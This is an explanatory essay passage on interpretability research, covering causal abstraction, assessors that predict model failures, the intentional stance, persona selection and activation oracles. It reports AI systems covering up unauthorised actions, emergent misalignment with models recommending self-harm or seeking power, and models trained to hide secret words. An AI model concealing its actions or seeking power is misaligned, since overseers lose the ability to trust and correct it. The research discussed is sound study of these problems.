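The most informative test used different names to train and test the map. No map worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, but for the trained model the flexible map still scored 100% and a linear map did reasonably well. The test therefore separated a network that had learned the task from one that had not, although both had perfect scores when the names overlapped.

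### Does a rock run every program?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a similar problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a naive definition of implementation, physical objects implement computations far too easily. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of different states. If we label the first state as the first step of a program, the second as the second step, and so on, the rock counts as running the program.

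David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if the parts of the program's state correspond to parts of the object and the causal relations between them match. The labelled rock fails this condition because the labels don't specify what the rock would have done with a different input.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones, because it holds even when the algorithm's causal structure must match the network's. Swapping u changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. But the theorem is narrower, because it covers only networks that are large enough and already solve the task.

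### Why should the map be linear?

An obvious remedy is to forbid flexible maps, and most researchers in effect do so by using only linear ones. This worked fairly well in the Pythia experiments, where the largest model's IIA under a linear map rose roughly as its ability to do the task improved. But the ban would be arbitrary if the only reason for it were that flexible maps give unwelcome results.

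Geiger and colleagues discuss two possible reasons for using linear maps. The first, which neuroscientists also give, is that if a linear map can find some information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily. The other is that researchers have found linear representations of sentiment, facts and arithmetic, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because researchers who search only with linear maps will find only linear representations.

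Some smaller networks also store information in ways that linear maps would miss. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the list as the vector's size. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but say that they cannot formally justify the preference. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

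Banning non-linear maps keeps the theorem from applying, but risks missing real mechanisms. It also doesn't solve the problem for the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues still found 159 perfect mappings using only neurons and cutoffs.

### Explanations that reach new cases

Geiger and colleagues would allow flexible maps in the definition of implementation. They say that a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps, and they accept even very strange maps as enough for implementation in a minimal sense. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

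Their example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether the shapes match (B₁), checks whether the faces match (B₂), and then compares the answers. A second system checks the shapes (D₁), works out the final answer directly from all four items (D₂), and reports it. It never checks the faces separately, but we can still recover B₂ from it, since the faces match exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. With a suitable map, this system therefore implements the first algorithm. But the map is awkward to use, because imitating the simple step of setting B₁ to "match" requires fixing D₁ and also rewiring D₂ so that it depends only on the faces.

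Geiger and colleagues think we would need nothing more if we only wanted to control this system on these inputs. But people usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. A child who checks each pair separately should be able to solve the puzzle when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. We have no reason to predict the same of the second system. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a useful map has to pick out things the system itself uses, and that the right restriction may differ between brains and networks, and between tasks.

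They cite evidence that this can work. Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate the variables in a model's computation, and found that this helped them predict the model's behaviour on variants of a task. For instance, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The test with new names in the Pythia experiments also supports this idea.

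This seems to be the best reply to the theorem, because it rules out maps that work like lookup tables without ruling out every non-linear representation. Researchers still have to decide which new cases matter, and a map that works for new names may fail for longer sentences. The reply is less helpful for XOR, which has only four possible inputs, so there are no new cases to try apart from noise.

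### Can simplicity decide?

If several accounts pass every test, scientists usually prefer the simplest. *Evaluating Explanations* includes simplicity in a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Another is being *hard to vary*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Roughly, nobody can adjust such an explanation to absorb awkward evidence without making it worse. The formal version gives an explanation E the score

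hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) measures how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

In the XOR case, this score measures only simplicity. A perfect explanation gives the observed data a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so only −k(E) remains. Many explanations can also be hard to vary at once, since each has to beat only its close neighbours. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Simplicity can also be measured by the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can disagree.

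Simplicity works better against flexible maps, provided that the map counts as part of the explanation. Suppose that a simple account gives a probability of 95% to each of its predictions, and 950 of 1,000 swaps come out as predicted. With logarithms to base 2, its log Acc is

950 × log₂ 0.95 + 50 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ −286

A flexible map that gets every swap right has a log Acc of 0, so it wins only if its description is less than 286 bits longer, about the length of 36 typed characters. A neural network with thousands of parameters would far exceed that limit. But with a million swaps, the limit grows to about 286,000 bits, so enough similar tests can make a complicated map look worthwhile.

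*Fruitfulness* is the most helpful virtue here. It is the probability that an explanation assigns to data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed. The maps for the untrained model failed the test with new names, which was a test of fruitfulness.

Requiring perfect scores can also favor more complicated explanations over simpler ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction, taken strictly, is all or nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. Suppose a network follows the puzzle algorithm except on one pair of faces. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly. But Geiger and colleagues note that the simpler algorithm lets us say the network mistook two different faces for the same face, which may better explain its error.

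### Better tests and more careful claims

Some accounts of the XOR network conflict only because researchers claim too much for them. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, A and B, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains only A passes the usual test, and so does one that contains only B. These results conflict only when someone calls one of the two *the* circuit, as Méloux and colleagues show researchers often do. The bank made the same mistake in its letter about debt.

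*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that, in this case, researchers can restore identifiability by also intervening on single components. If A were the only pathway, switching it off would destroy the behaviour. If the behaviour survives when A alone is off, and also when B alone is off, then neither is the only pathway. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component by showing that it has no effect.

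This is a good answer to the many circuits found in small networks, and it also takes account of the self-repair seen in larger ones. It helps less with the rival algorithms, since the 159 mappings had already passed tests that changed internal states. It doesn't help with unrestricted maps, because the theorem guarantees that the network will respond to every swap as the algorithm predicts.

Researchers can at least disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, as *Position* (2026) argues interpretability papers should. It gives the example of a well-known study by Wang and colleagues, who found a circuit in GPT-2 small for the same kind of name task as in the Pythia experiments but did not state whether it contained every pathway that mattered. Readers therefore cannot tell whether they had found *the* circuit or only *a* circuit.

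### One true decomposition?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject what they call "the One True Decomposition", the idea that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist, similarly, can study an organ, its cells or the molecules inside them, and each level has its own mechanisms. The most important level depends on what the biologist wants to know.

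Their main example is *feature splitting*. Depending on the settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrower ones. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that a broad division and a fine one can both be right, and that researchers should judge each by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

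This kind of pluralism is convincing for feature splitting, but it does not answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately held the purpose and the type of simplification fixed. An account in terms of cells is compatible with one in terms of molecules, but "the network computes H first" and "the network computes P and Q first" cannot both be complete accounts of the same neurons.

### Is prediction enough?

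One could also accept that the accounts conflict but deny that this matters. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, an explanation only has to help people predict or control a system, so two incompatible accounts that do this equally well are equally good. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions.

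This point was central to a dispute about Distributed Alignment Search, the standard method for finding linear alignments. Makelov and colleagues objected that its interventions can activate "dormant pathways" that the network does not normally use, so the explanation misdescribes the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and change the network's behaviour. Both sides can be right, because one wants an explanation to describe the mechanism accurately and the other wants it to be useful for prediction and control.

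On the pragmatic view, the XOR result is fairly harmless for someone who only wants to use that network. The view resolves the problem raised by the theorem only if predictions must hold for new inputs, as Geiger and colleagues require. Without that requirement, the maps for the untrained Pythia models would count as excellent explanations.

Even a pragmatist may need to rule out rival mechanisms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a proxy task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. Suppose an engineer wants to delete the bank network's rule about debt. Two accounts may predict every past decision equally well but place the rule in different neurons, and deleting the wrong neurons could leave the rule intact or damage the rule about new customers. An engineer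 who only wants to predict which applications the network will get wrong doesn't need to choose between the accounts, and may not need to look inside the network at all.

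## Can a model's successes and failures be predicted without knowing its mechanism?

The bank's engineer can try to predict the network's mistakes from its past results, without examining its internal workings. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues sketched this idea, proposing to predict a classifier's errors from age and gender. Researchers call such a meta-model an *assessor*. An assessor predicts a model's success on individual inputs, whereas scaling laws relate a model's average performance to its size and training.

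### Training one model to predict another's errors

An assessor for a large language model (LLM) takes four steps, which Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, set out as follows:

1. Run the target model on many items with known answers, and record a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure.
2. Describe each item in numbers, using only features that are available before the target model answers.
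3. Train a classifier to turn the description into a probability of success.
4. Check its predictions on new items.

Once trained, the assessor needs neither the right answer nor the target model's output. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small assessor caught almost half of a much larger model's failures before anyone ran the larger model. A bank would have trouble with step 1 because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its assessor could learn only about mistakes among approved loans.

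Researchers usually report two scores for step 4. *Discrimination* is how well the assessor separates successes from failures. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, researchers sort the predictions into bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

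ECE = Σ (share of items in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average prediction in the bin|

An assessor needs both a low ECE and a high AUROC. If a model solves 71% of items, predicting a 71% chance of success for every item gives an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5. An assessor that predicted 51% for every success and 50% for every failure would have an AUROC of 1, but its probabilities would be badly calibrated.

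### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory (IRT), the tool that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues borrowed from educational testing, predicts success without any description of the items. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and assumes that

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The slope a determines how sharply success falls as difficulty rises past ability. With a slope of 1, a model of ability 3 solves items of difficulty 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.73, 0.5 and 0.27. With a slope of 3, the probabilities would be 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The simplest version, the Rasch model, fixes the slope at 1. Researchers then look for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of successes and failures.

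*CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to the results of 11 AI agents (language models that use tools over many steps) on 250 software-security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top tier of agents, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the bottom tier. These chances imply that the top tier's ability is 1.2 units above the task's difficulty and the bottom tier's is 0.3 below it. On a task two units harder, the top tier's chance would be about 31% and the bottom tier's about 9%. Every agent tried every task four times, so ranking the agents by ability gives the same order as ranking them by success rate. The model adds a way to compare agents with tasks by placing both on the same scale. It predicts that even the strongest agent would fail more often than not on 66 of the tasks.

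Standard IRT can't estimate the difficulty of a task that nobody has attempted. In *Agent Psychometrics* (2026), Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore trained a regression to predict a coding task's difficulty from features such as its problem statement, tests and reference solution. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, this gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 from predicting each agent's average success rate. When they trained on three benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and predicted results on a fourth, the same combination of features gave an AUROC of 0.67 with one benchmark held out and 0.72 with another.

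*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows that a method can get a decent AUROC by knowing only the agents' abilities. If the attempts of many agents are pooled, a randomly chosen success probably came from a stronger agent than a randomly chosen failure. In the paper's data from 17 benchmarks, giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty scored 0.806, although this cannot rank any two tasks within a benchmark. The paper also measured how well predictions from task descriptions ranked tasks within benchmarks, and the rank correlation was 0.40 for familiar benchmarks and 0.23 for new ones. Task descriptions therefore contain some information about difficulty, but less than a high AUROC suggests.

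### The general-scales study

IRT's estimates of ability and difficulty also depend on which systems took the test, and AI systems change every few months. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build scales that stay fixed. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand that an item makes, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover *atypicality* (how unlikely it is that the item has appeared elsewhere) and *volume* (how long the item takes to read and complete). As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, or about one in 1,000 at level 4. A nineteenth number records how hard it is to guess the answer.

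OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, and their agreed ratings were close to GPT-4o's, with an average agreement index of 0.86 (0.7 usually counts as good). The researchers ran 15 language models on all the items. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and solved 62% of the items used for this estimate. Adding many copies of the hardest items would push that percentage below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3.

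For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict success from the 19 numbers. They compared it with two assessors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that used averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned for the job. The table gives the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones:

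| Test items | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model, though their probabilities were more accurate. Their main advantage was on unfamiliar items. Training was also much faster, taking four seconds per language model once GPT-4o had rated the items, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. Predictions on new benchmarks worsened most for models trained to reason at length. The AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

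These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published version, gives "approximately 88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint reports an AUROC of 0.88 for one and 0.87 for the other, so the 88% appears to be AUROC mislabelled as accuracy. The difference matters because GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so always predicting success would give 71% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

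Results would probably be weaker in ordinary use, for several reasons. The researchers started with 21,996 items and removed about a quarter, mostly because GPT-4o rated the question as ambiguous or subjective or the recorded answer as wrong, or because two automatic graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Real users often ask ambiguous questions. Part of the 0.84 may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, as in Krsteski and Meyer's data. The strongest model tested, o1, solved 84% of the items, so a newer model would leave an assessor few failures to learn from. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that errors in the grading and the ratings lower the scores, so better graders might raise them.

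An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and guessability still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks. Many failures are therefore predictable from features such as a question's length or whether it is multiple choice, which have little to do with the ability the benchmark's designers wanted to test. An assessor without these three features reached 0.83, so the other demands contain much of the same information.

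### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

In IRT, more ability never reduces the chance of success, but a model can have too little or too much of a tendency such as caution. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such tendencies *propensities*. One of its items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a model that maximises expected value picks the $30 gamble. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500.

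They therefore give each item an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two logistic curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, and A is a constant that makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. The curves are also steeper for narrow bands, so that the probability at each limit stays near 0.5. In the gambling example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the probability of success is 1 at θ = −1, about 0.54 at either limit and 0.04 at θ = 3. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary IRT curve.

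To test the method, the researchers used prompts to push 12 models towards or away from each of four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. The measured values mostly followed the prompts, usually with correlations of at least 0.9. This suggests that the scale responds to real differences in behaviour, and using it doesn't require ascribing beliefs or desires to the model.

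They then added propensity bands to the 18 demand levels and trained new assessors on six existing benchmarks. On benchmarks left out of training, the average AUROC rose by 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On familiar benchmarks, the average gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The improvement on new benchmarks is small but probably real. It does not show that the models' propensities caused their failures, because the bands also add information about the questions, and any such information might help an assessor.

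### Do demand profiles explain or only summarise?

Zhou and colleagues think their scales can both predict and explain results. Suppose a model has the abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question makes the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They would predict failure and explain it by the model's second ability, which is 2 when the question demands 4. They call this explanation causal.

Philosophers contrast mechanistic models with *phenomenal* ones, which only describe a regularity, such as the law that all metals expand when heated. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, writing about neuroscience in 2011, argued that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the underlying mechanism and the dependencies between them correspond to causal relations between those parts.

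By this standard, an assessor explains nothing about the network. A demand level describes a question, and the study does not identify anything inside a language model that corresponds to logical reasoning ability. The random forest predicts success directly from the demands, without using the model's ability profile.

A looser standard, which draws on Woodward's work on causation, requires only that an explanation show what would have happened if things had been different. A demand profile could meet it by correctly predicting whether the model would have succeeded on a less demanding version of the question. But the study compares different questions without altering any. Questions that demand more logical reasoning also tend to demand more abstraction (the correlation is above 0.8), so it is hard to tell which demand caused a failure. Ge and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they can't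 tell whether a task's tests and reference solution, which help predict its difficulty, create that difficulty or only reveal it. They suggest constructing versions of a task that differ in one respect. For an exam question, one could replace a technical term with its definition and see whether the model then succeeds. This could establish a cause of failure without looking inside the network.

Explaining a failure by low ability is also partly circular. Researchers define a model's ability as the level of demand at which its success rate drops to 50%, so saying that it failed because its ability was too low comes close to saying that it usually fails such questions. The explanation is still informative because it singles out one demand and relies on results from other questions, so it could turn out to be wrong.

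To get a prediction from the profile, someone has to decide how to combine the abilities. In the four-ability example, the logistic curve gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Multiplying them gives a 7% chance of success, which fits the predicted failure. Their geometric mean is 52%, which makes success about as likely as failure. Zhou and colleagues tried several averages like this on the full profiles. The one that discriminated best had an AUROC of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.11, compared with 0.84 and 0.01 for the random forest. The ability profile, the part of the method that most resembles an explanation, therefore predicted less well than a classifier that did not use it.

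Demand profiles seem better at explaining why tests disagree. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests require very different levels of ability. Knowing this gives us less reason to conclude from either score that language models can or cannot reason.

A summary may be enough for a user to decide whether to send a question to a model. But an engineer who wants to fix the model's failures needs to know what to change, and a demand profile does not point to any part of the network.

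### When the past stops being a guide

Suppose a system has succeeded on all 300 inputs it was given. A system that failed 1% of the time would succeed on all 300 only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so a failure rate above 1% is unlikely. But this assumes that the system stays the same and that future inputs come from the same source as past ones.

Companies often replace their models. Suppose an old version solved 80 of 100 items, and an update fixes ten of its failures but breaks ten of its successes. The new version still solves 80, but an assessor that predicted the old one perfectly now mispredicts 20 items. To avoid collecting full results for every version, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a *generic* assessor on the results of many models, describing each model by its successes and failures on a small set of reference items. A new version then has to answer only the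 reference items. For familiar kinds of question, this worked about as well as an assessor trained on the new model's full results, and randomly chosen reference items were as good as carefully selected ones. On unfamiliar questions, every type of assessor did worse and none was clearly best.

Assessors can perform worse on changed inputs than the averages suggest. On new benchmarks, the assessor that used word embeddings had an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o, below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. It tended to assign higher probabilities of success to the questions GPT-4o got wrong than to those it got right.

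A record of successes and failures can also leave out the reasons for them. Krsteski and Meyer give two examples from SWE-bench Verified. Agents solved one task only 9% of the time, although its features suggested average difficulty. An OpenAI audit had found that the task's description left out necessary information. Agents solved the other task 72% of the time, and the audit had discussed it as a case of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the solution in training. IRT would simply rate the first task as hard and the second as easy. But completing the description could make the first task easy, and success on the second is little evidence that a model can solve similar new problems. Krsteski and Meyer suggest finding such cases by comparing a task's predicted difficulty with its observed difficulty. As expected, the first task was harder than predicted and the second was easier,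 but two examples are a weak test of the method.

Knowing the mechanism can help predict how a model will handle cases its record doesn't cover. Knowing that the bank's network applies its debt rule to everyone would let the engineer predict that it will refuse a heavily indebted applicant unlike any it has processed before. Retraining can change the mechanism too, so the engineer would have to check that the network still applies the rule.

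## Is it sound to describe a network in terms of beliefs, goals and thoughts?

People also predict what a system will do by asking what it wants and what it believes. A chess player decides that the computer wants to capture the queen, and an office worker complains that a chatbot misunderstood the question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public summary of research on the company's Claude models, describes the numbers inside the network as encoding "Claude's thoughts". Like any other meta-model, such a description can match a system's behaviour without matching its workings.

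### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies of prediction, which Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies to trained networks:

- The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. It works for everything, but predicting a chess computer this way would mean calculating the flow of electrons through its chips.
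- The *design stance* uses the functions of the parts. To predict a chainsaw, you would look at a diagram of its moving parts.
- The *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer treats it as an agent that believes the pieces are where they are and wants to win. If the computer has 30 legal moves, a good player can rank them and expect it to play one of the best four, without knowing anything about the program.

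Dennett thinks the intentional stance is legitimate because it picks up real patterns. Suppose a picture of a chessboard is made of 10,000 black and white dots, 100 of which have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 10,000 bits. Describing the picture as a chessboard with 100 wrong dots takes only about 1,400, since 14 bits are enough to specify the position of each one. The shorter description works because the pattern is really there, although it is imperfect and no single dot contains it. Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort, and that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance has them. Jerry Fodor disagreed. He held that beliefs are real states underlying behaviour, and that successful prediction could at most be evidence of them.

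Dennett applied the stance even to thermostats, where it gains little. "It wants the room at 22 degrees" predicts no more than "the heating comes on below 22 degrees". The stance is more useful when a design description is missing or too long to use, which is the usual situation with a large network. (Circuits are an attempt to supply one.)

### Reasons good enough to judge a decision

Zerilli uses the stance for a narrower purpose. When a system refuses someone parole or a loan, that person needs to judge whether the decision was justified. Zerilli argues that an explanation is often sufficient for this if it has the form of a reason and lets people predict what the system will do, even if it is incomplete or doesn't follow the steps of the computation.

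Zerilli argues partly that people already accept such explanations from one another. A council that limits the height of buildings might explain that it wants to protect the local parks and believes the limit is necessary, and people don't ask for brain scans of the councillors to support this. A network that takes over an official's job should therefore be held to the same standard, unless there is some special reason to ask for more. Zerilli also argues that the two features are valuable in themselves. The applicant can understand a short explanation, and successful predictions help to confirm that the reasons given were the real ones. Prediction alone would not be enough, because you could predict a system perfectly by running a copy of it without knowing why it acts as it does.

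In Zerilli's parole example, the inputs serve as the network's beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalisations it learned in training serve as its background beliefs. Suppose it learned three generalisations: prisoners are high risk if their offence scores above 8 out of 10 and they are over 21, high risk if they have more than a certain number of past episodes, and low risk if they behaved well. These make it easy to predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with an offence scored at 7 will get a low rating. If the network also linked Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner could challenge its decision without knowing its weights.

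A list of beliefs can also leave out how the network weighs them. In the example, a well-behaved 30-year-old whose offence scores 9 is high risk by the first rule and low risk by the last, so we can't predict the rating without knowing how the network weighs the two. Zerilli notes that such beliefs may hold only near a particular case and may contradict the system's more general ones. The reasons people give have the same gap, but people have a lifetime's practice in guessing how others weigh things.

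Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, at the level of design. They need one if the stated reasons do not predict the system's behaviour, or if engineers want to repair or improve it. They may also need one for a very simple system, whose output may not amount to a decision at all, or when nobody can evaluate the reason given. For example, one system associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively. Knowing that the system "believes" asthma is a good sign does not tell a doctor whether to act on it. Even a full account of the network might not help, since the missing fact is how hospitals treat these patients.

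Zerilli's argument covers systems trained on labelled examples. Zerilli assumes that these systems have no ulterior motives, so people can take their reasons at face value. This is fair for a network that only turns prison records into scores, but it is not a safe assumption about newer language models that act over many steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. One can still take the intentional stance towards such a system, but cannot rely on its own account of its reasons.

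### Where human expectations go wrong

Observers who take the intentional stance fill in most of the details from their experience of people. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this kind of inference works for language models. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can too, as a person with that belief would. The paper scored an explanation by how often the model's answers to altered questions matched what readers inferred from it. The scores were low for the models tested, including GPT-4, and explanations that people found plausible were no more predictive than others. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that an explanation can be convincing without helping readers predict the model's other answers.

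People also misjudge what a model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 judgements of how people's expectations changed after they saw a model answer a question rightly or wrongly. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models did not always perform as they expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions that people chose to give them. A plausible explanation is that a person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve a related easier one, so an impressive answer makes observers too confident about the model's other answers.

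These results count more against careless use of the intentional stance than against the stance itself. Dennett judges the stance by how well it predicts behavior, so an observer whose predictions about a model keep failing has either ascribed the wrong beliefs to it or applied the stance where the pattern no longer holds.

A second objection is that predicting a network's outputs correctly doesn't reveal what is inside it. For example, a decision tree that uses postal district can match a network that uses income. Zerilli gives the example of a risk model that uses age and criminal history but not race. An explanation that cites race might still predict the model's scores well. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but valuable, because it draws attention to a real correlation. But it would give the wrong answer to a court deciding whether the system used race. A claim about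 an inner state therefore needs a test that separates that state from everything that usually goes with it.

### Whose beliefs are they?

Language models learn from text by many people and can write as a pirate or a professor, so it may make more sense to ascribe beliefs and goals to the character a model is playing than to the network. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, people can predict much of what the model does by asking what this assistant would do.

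The proposal helps explain *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models trained to give risky financial advice have gone on to recommend self-harm or express a wish for power. On the character account, training on bad advice makes the model more likely to play the sort of person who would give it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this. Some directions in the model's internal activity were associated with misaligned characters, and adjusting them changed how misaligned the model was.

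However, the prediction depends heavily on the training data. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained six models on bad medical advice, risky finance or extreme sports, with ordinary conversation making up half of the training data. Only one of the six became broadly misaligned. The others gave bad advice on one subject and mostly behaved well elsewhere, which would be a strange combination in a person. An account in terms of character can accommodate this result afterwards by describing a more complicated character, but predicting it would have been more impressive.

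### Asking a second model

Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted a machine to write such descriptions. Their *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token. We can call any model that answers such questions a *describer*.

They start with a copy of the target model and give it a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by some placeholder tokens. After an early layer, they add the target's activation v to the describer's own internal state h at each placeholder, having scaled v to the length of h:

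h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

They then train the describer on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, it answers questions about the target's hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The researchers know the right answers because they chose the text.

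Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these models would help a user guess a secret word without saying it. Given only activations, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. When the secret was a coded instruction, it was right 59% of the time, against 52%. This is impressive because the oracle had never been trained on activations from models with secrets, but it still got the secret word wrong about four times out of five. The researchers warn that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

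A correct answer may also come from somewhere other than the target's internal state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined a common test in which the describer reads activations from text about a country, such as the United States, and has to name its currency. They compared a trained describer with an ordinary copy of the same model that was given the text but no activations. For Llama 3, both were right 64% of the time. For Ministral, the copy was right 68% of the time and the describer 61%. Both could name the dollar from their own training once they had the country. The test therefore can't show that the describer reads anything from the target except which country the text mentions.

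Li and colleagues then invented people with attributes such as favourite foods and sports, and taught these facts to either the target or the describer, but not both. When only the target had been taught the facts, and the names and attributes were made up, the describers scored zero. When only the describer had been taught them, its answers matched the invented facts between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses may explain some of the matches, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers. But none of the answers can have come from the target, which had not been taught about these people.

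Activation oracles do somewhat better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues taught facts about invented people only to the target model. The oracle then recovered about 14% of the facts for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while the untrained version of the method recovered about 5% for the open models. The oracle must have extracted some of the facts from the activations, but it missed most of what the targets had learned. The open models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

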